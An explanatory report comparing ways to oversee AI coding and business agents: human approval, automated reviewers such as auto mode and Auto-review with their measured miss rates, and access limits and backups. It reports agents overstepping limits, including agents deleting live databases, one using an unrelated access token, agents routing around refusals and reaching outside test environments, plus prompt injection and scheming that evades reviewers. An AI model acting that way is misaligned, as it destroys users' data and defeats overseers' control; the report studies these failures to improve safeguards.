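His second point is that if a reviewer simply refuses a command, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide that deleting it is a valid step, even if no attacker has misled it. Brandwine says that agents do better when they know the reason for a refusal, for example that the deletion would affect live customers, and when the original instructions include the constraint. This complicates the power to refuse, the fourth condition for meaningful review, because the agent may reach the result the reviewer rejected by a route that nobody showed her.

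Clubic reports that Amazon now prefers permission rules enforced by software, while keeping some human supervision. Brandwine speaks from experience but doesn't report what share of problems reviewers catch, and his employer sells tools for running agents, so his account is best treated as informed testimony. Amazon also moved towards closer human review after its outages.

He also complains, correctly, that people are inconsistent, but inconsistency is not entirely a weakness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists in the field usually treat variation in human performance as a fault to eliminate, although few of their safety measures would work without people's ability to adjust. The maintainer who refused the malicious change in AISI's tests was under pressure to approve it. A fixed rule would also have blocked the change, but only if somebody had foreseen the case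 and written the rule.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

One of the best-known examples of nominal review comes from health insurance and involves no AI agent. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check the test or treatment on a claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

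At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 45 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that PxDx denied nobody care because the check came after treatment, but a denial at that stage can still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna plan members sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

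If comparing two codes requires no medical judgement, as Cigna could argue, then 1.2 seconds was enough, but the doctor's signature added nothing to the comparison. ProPublica noted that many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which would explain the signature. This is close to Green's prediction that an organisation will satisfy a legal safeguard with a person who does not examine the case. Doctors could have reviewed these claims properly, however, if Cigna had employed enough of them and expected them to open the patients' files.

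### Impossible, or badly arranged?

Most of the critics' evidence concerns review that is badly set up. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is verifying a computer's decisions in real time, and her paper ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to support oversight, not abandon it, and much of their paper is about how. All three positions conflict with the claim that people can never review a machine's work.

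They do justify shifting the burden of proof. Companies and lawmakers tend to assume that human review works until an accident shows otherwise. Green would require a government agency to produce evidence, before it adopts an algorithm, that people can oversee it in the way proposed. A company could test an approval gate by mixing known-bad requests into the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Until it has done something like this, it has no good reason to count the gate as a safeguard. A company that bought agents for their speed should also take little comfort in hearing that its review is only "badly arranged", because a better arrangement may remove most of that speed.

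The critics disagree about what should replace approval at speed. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. Where a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, she wants the computer to make them at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Green would shift the main decision from individual cases to whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve its use. That review can take months without delaying any single decision, but a company that replaces the model behind its agent several times a year would have to keep repeating it.

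Brandwine's remedy conflicts most directly with Bainbridge's older argument. If software approves or blocks the routine actions, people get fewer requests and should tire less. But they are left with the rare, difficult cases and little everyday practice, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Mitchell and colleagues would have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers would not take that idea seriously. She expected the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, to require the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

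## The case for automated reviewers, and how well they do

Replacing the human reviewer with software removes most of the review load. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an automated reviewer for coding agents and reports a median decision time of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, one copy of the reviewer would need 64 minutes to check the 1,200 actions that the invented fleet of twenty agents took in an hour, and a company could run two copies to go faster. A person spending three minutes on each action would need 60 hours.

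Automated reviewers also don't get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, while the catch rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer stayed level. But a level catch rate is useful only if it is high, and most published rates come from companies that sell the reviewers.

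### Who makes the case

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an automated reviewer into their coding agents. Anthropic's is called auto mode, and OpenAI's is called Auto-review. Both companies gain when customers can leave agents running for hours. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most enthusiastic users switched to it first.

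*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that coding agents soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) adds that frequent permission prompts lead people to remove their own safeguards. Some users turn the prompts off, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed the agent to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything. If people behave this way, the fair comparison for an automated reviewer is a distracted person or no review at all, and it can be worth having even if a careful expert would do better.

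Google Cloud makes a similar argument about defending networks against hackers. When its chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, launched new security agents at the company's annual conference, he described "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", which TechRadar used as its headline. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the median time between a hacker breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This supports deSouza's argument, because no security team can investigate a break-in within 22 seconds. But attackers set that pace, whereas a company could slow down its own coding agents. Google Cloud, which sells the security agents, also writes that "human management remains essential".

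### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so auto mode always allows it. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the developer can review the changes later. A classifier, which is a language model, allows or blocks everything else, including operating system commands, web requests, edits outside the project and starting other agents. Users can write rules for commands that should always run, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

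The classifier first gives a one-word answer, and is told to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this fast filter and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the classifier receives the same information again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some harmful actions that the filter had correctly flagged, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer false alarms.

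Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent prepares to delete a dozen of them from the company's shared server. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user might have meant only the branches on her own computer, so the classifier should block the deletion. The classifier also has more than twenty rules against specific kinds of action, such as disabling security logs or sending internal data outside the company.

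The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, the agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept this. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's commands and searches, because a web page or file can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, an attack called prompt injection. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier got worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. But without them, the classifier lacks some relevant information. For example, if the agent cancels a job called abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that name from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

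After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the decision. This partly answers Brandwine's complaint that an agent will look for another way to get the same result if a reviewer simply refuses. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands the decision to a person. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, auto mode shuts it down.

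These limits matter because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to miss a harmful action. If the miss rate is 17% and attempts are independent, an agent that tries a harmful action three times has a 43% chance of getting it through at least once. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next. But a reviewer that allowed unlimited attempts would still offer much less protection than you would expect from its miss rate.

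Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as safer than turning off permission prompts, but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283.

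### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files and websites it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives the first agent's visible messages and command results, and it can look up missing facts. It could find out whose job abc123 is, but it is also more exposed to misleading text from the agent or a malicious web page. Codex stops after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty.

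Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often.

An approval rate of 99% doesn't show that the reviewer is good, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Anthropic's own users approve 97% of prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The catch rate is more informative. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added attacks that deleted or altered data,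 the catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, mainly, according to Trębacz and colleagues, because the reviewer judged the missed cases not serious enough to block. They don't give the number of cases behind any of these rates.

### Anthropic's own results

In Anthropic's March figures, the false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions, so the classifier wrongly blocked about 40. The miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 real overeager actions, of which the classifier allowed about nine. With a random sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and this sample wasn't random. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest to catch.

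Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic has tried rewriting the instructions but hasn't found a fix that is worth its side effects. It says the 17% is a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who examines every action carefully.

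By August, Anthropic had more evidence from a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

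The unseen attacks are the better test, since Anthropic could tune the classifier to the others. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen set, the reported changes would bring that down to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were. It also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. These attacks could be harder to catch than everyday mistakes, or easier, since stealing data is more clearly wrong than an ambiguous cleanup.

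Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged them for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

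Auto mode's large apparent advantage depends on which sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which caused serious harm. If the software flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. A gap like this could arise because auto mode sessions run longer, which gives the software more chances to flag something harmless. The bias could also go the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Finding out would require the share of all sessions in each mode that caused serious harm, which Anthropic doesn't report.

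Users also chose which mode to use. A developer might have kept manual approval for work on live databases and used auto mode for small experiments. Manual sessions would then cause more serious harm regardless of who reviewed them. Randomly assigning similar tasks to the two modes would address both problems.

A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs has a clearer design. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so the models were resisting almost every attack and auto mode had little left to stop. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's model, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds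 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore stronger evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than the headline comparison suggests. OpenAI has since released a new version.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files with a tool that actually steals data before it runs the tests. The command would look like an ordinary part of the task, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

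### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode in April 2026 and got a much worse result (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits often weren't. The tasks were deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a particular ticket, but similarly named jobs belong to other tickets or other people. The researchers had listed in advance what the agent was and was not authorised to touch.

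The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond its authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, a false alarm rate of 19.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the reviewer made little difference.

Part of the gap from Anthropic's 17% comes from the file edits that auto mode doesn't check. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list directly. It made 93 changes through file edits, 51 of them unauthorised, and auto mode allowed them all. Outside the test, this matters only where project files control a live system, such as servers managed through configuration files. Version control can restore such a file, but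 it can't undo what the live system did before the file was restored.

But file edits explain less than half of the difference. Among the 160 changes that the classifier checked, it still missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%). The main reason is probably that the researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to judge whether the user had consented to each change. Most of Anthropic's own misses came from the same judgement. The classifier often lacks the information to judge this, because it doesn't receive the results that would show who owns a job. In everyday use, many harmful actions go further beyond what the user asked for and are easier to recognise. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

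The test still casts doubt on whether auto mode reliably blocks some of the actions Anthropic gives as examples. Anthropic says it is designed to stop an agent from deleting branches after a vague request to clean them up, or from guessing which job to cancel. In the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations. The samples are small and come from one agent model, run once per request in simulated systems. Another AI model judged which actions were unauthorised, although a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

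Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 128 requests on a later version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of a repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, so the 81% may be out of date. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, followed up with a larger set of requests, but they switched confirmations off to study the agents alone. When the agents acted on these vague instructions, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the product and model, so a reviewer would have many mistakes to catch.

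Two later tests did include auto mode. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every action the experimenters presented when the user's own message asked for it. This is reasonable if users understand what they are asking for, but *Shall We Approve?* describes two cases where they would not have. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, which also overwrote the source code. In the other, the user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands.

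*Shall We Approve?* proposes a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy and receives a short report of the effects. In two chosen cases, it blocked the command, and the agent then did the work safely by another route. These cases suggest that some of auto mode's misses come from a lack of information that a better design could supply, but they are too few and too selective to establish a catch rate. A trial run also cannot show what will happen after an email reaches a customer.

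### Blind spots that the agent and reviewer share

The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model checking another Claude model, and Codex reviews Codex. If an agent treats a database with "test" in its name as safe to delete, a reviewer with similar training may do the same. Adding a second similar reviewer would then help little.

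Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic's design goes further by having the classifier judge the action without seeing the agent's explanations.

Giving the reviewer a different job is a good answer to the worry that the agent will persuade it, but a weaker answer to the worry that the two share the same ignorance. The reviewer may still have no information showing that the "test" database is also the one customers use. More information might help, and so might a model from another company, though two companies' models can also learn the same wrong assumption from similar training data. The stress test's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had named for the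 classifier, but the test can't show how much that similarity matters because the researchers didn't try a different reviewer on the same actions.

Shared blind spots also affect how to read the published rates. When testers measure a reviewer on an agent's real mistakes, the misses include any errors that the reviewer and the agent share. Artificial attacks written by someone else may leave those errors out. Anthropic's 17% is therefore more relevant to this objection than Apollo's 7%, even though it comes from only 52 real cases.

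Different people tend to miss different things, but thousands of companies may use the same automated reviewer. An attacker can practise on a copy at home, find a command that gets past it, and use that command against all of them. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving actions. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks.

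### Testing on real harmful actions

Independent tests on real harmful actions would settle much of this. With about 600 such actions, the uncertainty around a 17% miss rate would span six percentage points, compared with roughly twenty for Anthropic's 52. The sample should include actions whose harm was discovered only later, as well as those a person refused at the time. Researchers could then give the same actions, mixed with harmless ones, to auto mode, Auto-review, a reviewer built on another company's model, and people handling a realistic number of requests.

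Automated reviewers are hard for outsiders to evaluate because harmful actions are rare, and the companies that sell or use the agents hold the records of them and have commercial and privacy reasons not to share them. Outsiders can study Auto-review's code and policy because OpenAI publishes both. Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's code or offered it as a separate system, so *Ajar* had to test it inside Claude Code and could score only the actions that the agent proposed.

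## The case for limiting agents so that review can come later

Limiting what an agent can do works even if nobody recognises a harmful action before it runs, whereas a human approver or an automated reviewer has to recognise the action in time. If an agent's login cannot delete databases, the agent will not delete one, however badly it misreads its instructions, and a person can read the log the next morning. The engineer Alexey Grigorev reached this view after an agent erased his live database. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discusses why limits on an agent's access matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

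A simple formula shows what limits change. If an agent takes r harmful actions an hour, each costs d, and T hours pass before somebody stops it, then

loss = r · d · T

Reviewers try to reduce the rate of harmful actions by catching them before they take effect, and people watching the agent try to notice problems sooner. A limit can reduce the damage each action does, or cap the total. Suppose a customer service agent starts issuing 60 wrong refunds an hour, each for £40. If an employee notices after five hours, the company has lost £12,000. With a cap of £1,000 a day on refunds, it loses at most £1,000 that day, however long she takes to notice.

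### What each limit does

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. An agent that updates billing software has to edit code and run tests, but it rarely needs a password for the live customer database. Somebody can check the list of permissions once, before the agent starts, when no requests are waiting for approval. But many systems offer only broad permissions, so a key meant for one small job may also allow much more.

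Isolation gives the agent a copy of the system to work on. The agent can delete anything in the copy, and a developer checks the result before any changes reach the live system. This way, she reviews one finished piece of work, which may be long, instead of several hundred actions.

In a staged release, a company releases a change to a few customers first. If a company has 500,000 customers and its new billing code overcharges them, releasing the code to 1% of them for a day limits the error to 5,000 bills. This works only if the fault appears within that day and somebody is looking for it.

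Backups help if they survive the action that destroyed the original and are kept for longer than it takes to notice the fault. A company that keeps backups for seven days can recover from a deletion it notices the same afternoon, but if an agent has been altering invoices unnoticed for three weeks, every backup the company still has contains altered invoices.

Spending and rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time, as the refund cap does. An automatic stop goes further and halts the agent when some measurement, such as deletions per minute, crosses a threshold. The agent then waits for a person, so if that person reacts slowly, the agent sits idle instead of doing more damage. This is considerably better than having a human on the loop with only a stop button, but someone has to choose the right measurement beforehand.

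### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets had to deal with machines that act faster than people long before AI agents existed. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, which was ordinary software, not AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes how the router lost the company over $460 million. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

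In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the switch still turned on Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

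Knight had installed the code a few servers at a time, but the programme had not started, so nobody could see the code handle the new orders during the rollout. On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders to the market without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

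Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees noticed a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. Knight might have needed a higher limit for normal business, but at that pace even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router within a minute.

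The SEC also concluded that a second person checking the installation could have averted the loss, so the Knight case supports human review as well as limits. But that check would have happened days before trading began, when no orders were waiting. Once trading began, people took 45 minutes to stop a fault that cost over $10 million a minute.

### Checks before each trade

Knight was already required to have automatic limits under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. No person has to approve an ordinary order. Knight paid $12 million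 to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule gives people the slower tasks. Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, the broker reviews its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies them. People also choose the thresholds. According to a legal summary republished on Mondaq, SEC staff declined to specify how to set them, beyond asking for "reasonable business judgment".

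A trading error at Citigroup in London allows a direct comparison of prompts and limits. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that allowed it. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

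Further controls blocked about $7 billion before trading and suspended another $163 billion during it. The trading algorithm was also spreading its orders over the rest of the day, so most of the remainder was still unsold when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken order, and lost $48 million. Neither of the two prompts stopped any of the order, although better ones might have.

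The limits had gaps too. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* found that a hard block on an order's total value would have stopped all $444 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but nobody had added one in London. The FCA also found that Citigroup had loosened another control during the market volatility at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed whether the new setting still worked.

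These cases show that limits can stop large errors, but not how often they do. An order that a broker's software rejects rarely becomes public, so the known cases are mostly failures. The controls also need continuing attention. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that TD Securities had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of warnings until July 2025, 14 years after brokers first had to comply with the rule.

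### Pauses for the whole market

Exchanges can also stop all trading at once. American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The halts are automatic, but people set the thresholds in advance, and traders decide during a pause whether they still want to trade.

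In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days. On 16 March the index reached that threshold one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. The group's members came from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large investment and trading firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. Prices kept falling on some of those days. On 16 March the index closed down 12%, and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without a halt.

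Academic findings on circuit breakers conflict. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) used a model and market data to argue that volatility rises near the threshold and makes a halt more likely, which is known as a "magnet effect". *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found instead that trading slows as the market nears the threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that China's halts in January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

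The magnet effect matters less for a company's own agents. Traders may rush to sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell during it, but a billing agent has no such reason to hurry. The evidence on market pauses is therefore a poor guide to whether an automatic stop would work for agents. Knight's case is closer, because a single company needed to halt its own malfunctioning software. Trading can resume after 15 minutes, but an agent should not restart until somebody has found out why it stopped.

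### Two deleted databases

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud, which he managed with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save a little money. A setup mistake on a new laptop then left the software with a wrong record of what was live. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that the software erased the course platform's real system when it should only have deleted duplicates.

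An approval prompt could have helped here, because Terraform can list its intended changes before making them. Grigorev let the agent produce that list and make the changes without reading the list himself. He later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. If he had read the list carefully, he would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

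Other safeguards would have worked even if Grigorev had been careless. If he had followed the agent's advice and kept the sites separate, work on one would have been much less likely to delete the other. Deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a database, would have blocked the command. The backups were vulnerable because the deletion also removed the recovery snapshots, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports. Amazon's support staff restored the data, including 1,943,200 rows in a single table, but the site came back only late in the evening, after an early-morning phone call. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and independent backups.

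In April 2026 a similar accident happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when its login details failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. According to a post collected by bubbles.town, it found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live storage, and the agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

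In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane complains that the cloud provider Railway required no confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The deletion therefore removed both. PocketOS used a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the lost data from its own off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

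Nobody watching the agent could have intervened within nine seconds. A prompt would have given Crane a chance to refuse, but he might have assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment, as the task did. A token restricted to web addresses would have made the deletion impossible. If that restriction had failed, a recent backup stored elsewhere would have shortened the 30-hour crisis. The restricted token and the backup both look more valuable than a prompt in this case. However, much of the public account comes from Crane, who had reason to emphasise Railway's part in the accident.

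### Actions that nobody can take back

The most serious objection to relying on later review is that a company cannot always undo an agent's mistakes. It can restore a database, and it might recover a mistaken payment if the recipient cooperates. But it can only apologise for an offensive email that a customer has already read, and it cannot take back a leaked customer list. Reviewing the leak afterwards can only prevent another one.

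Whether an act is reversible depends partly on other people. In 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 securities, and did not know the full extent of the problem for nearly 90 minutes, according to RTTNews' *SEC fines NYSE 9 mln over 2023 trading disruption*. The market could still cancel more than 4,000 trades because its members trade under shared rules. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure* reports that the exchange still paid over $5.77 million to members that claimed losses. Most agents work without comparable rules. Reid and colleagues observe that a company can control its agents throughout its own systems, but does not have the same control when they deal with other organisations or the open internet.

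Supporters of limits reply that some limits take effect before any harm occurs. An agent that reads customer records may not need internet access, and one that searches the web may not need the records. Giving these jobs to separate agents makes a leak much harder. An outbox can hold an agent's emails for an hour so that they can be cancelled during that time. For actions that remain irreversible, a company can require human approval. If one in 200 of the invented fleet's 1,200 hourly actions needed approval, the reviewer would get six requests an hour. At three minutes each, her review load would be 0.3. This position therefore includes human approval for a small number of actions, as Garcia and the Singapore Consensus also recommend.

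### Limits that people set wrongly

People make mistakes when they configure limits. Knight never connected its $2 million limit, and PocketOS stored a token with far more permissions than its job required. In 2026, agents at several AI laboratories reached systems outside their test environments because people had set up the barriers wrongly. Nolan reports that Amazon blames "user error" for a December outage in which its own coding agent had made changes. A reviewer who misses one harmful action may still catch the next, but a missing limit lets every such action through until somebody notices.

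People can test the limits on an agent in advance. A company can create a dummy database, tell the agent to delete it, and see whether the deletion fails. It can also restore a backup onto a spare machine to check that it works. These tests take hours, but nobody has to repeat them for every action.

Several limits together protect better than one, provided they do not share a weakness. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Grigorev's snapshots and PocketOS's backups lacked this independence, because in each case one deletion removed both the database and its copies. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure of safety unless somebody has also checked what they have in common.

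Limits also leave people with a lot to review later. The staff who ignored Knight's 97 emails had more than an hour before the market opened. At Citigroup, the desk monitoring trades did not pass on any of 284 alerts, and another team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. These lapses may do less harm when the stakes are lower, and reviewers can start with the cases where an agent ran into a limit. But an agent can make many small errors without reaching any limit, and if nobody reads the logs, the backups may expire before anyone finds the errors.

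### What tight limits cost

A coding agent that cannot access live systems is little help to an engineer trying to fix an outage. An agent without internet access cannot look up an unfamiliar error message. Companies buy agents partly for such work, and employees under pressure will be tempted to grant broad access and may then forget to withdraw it.

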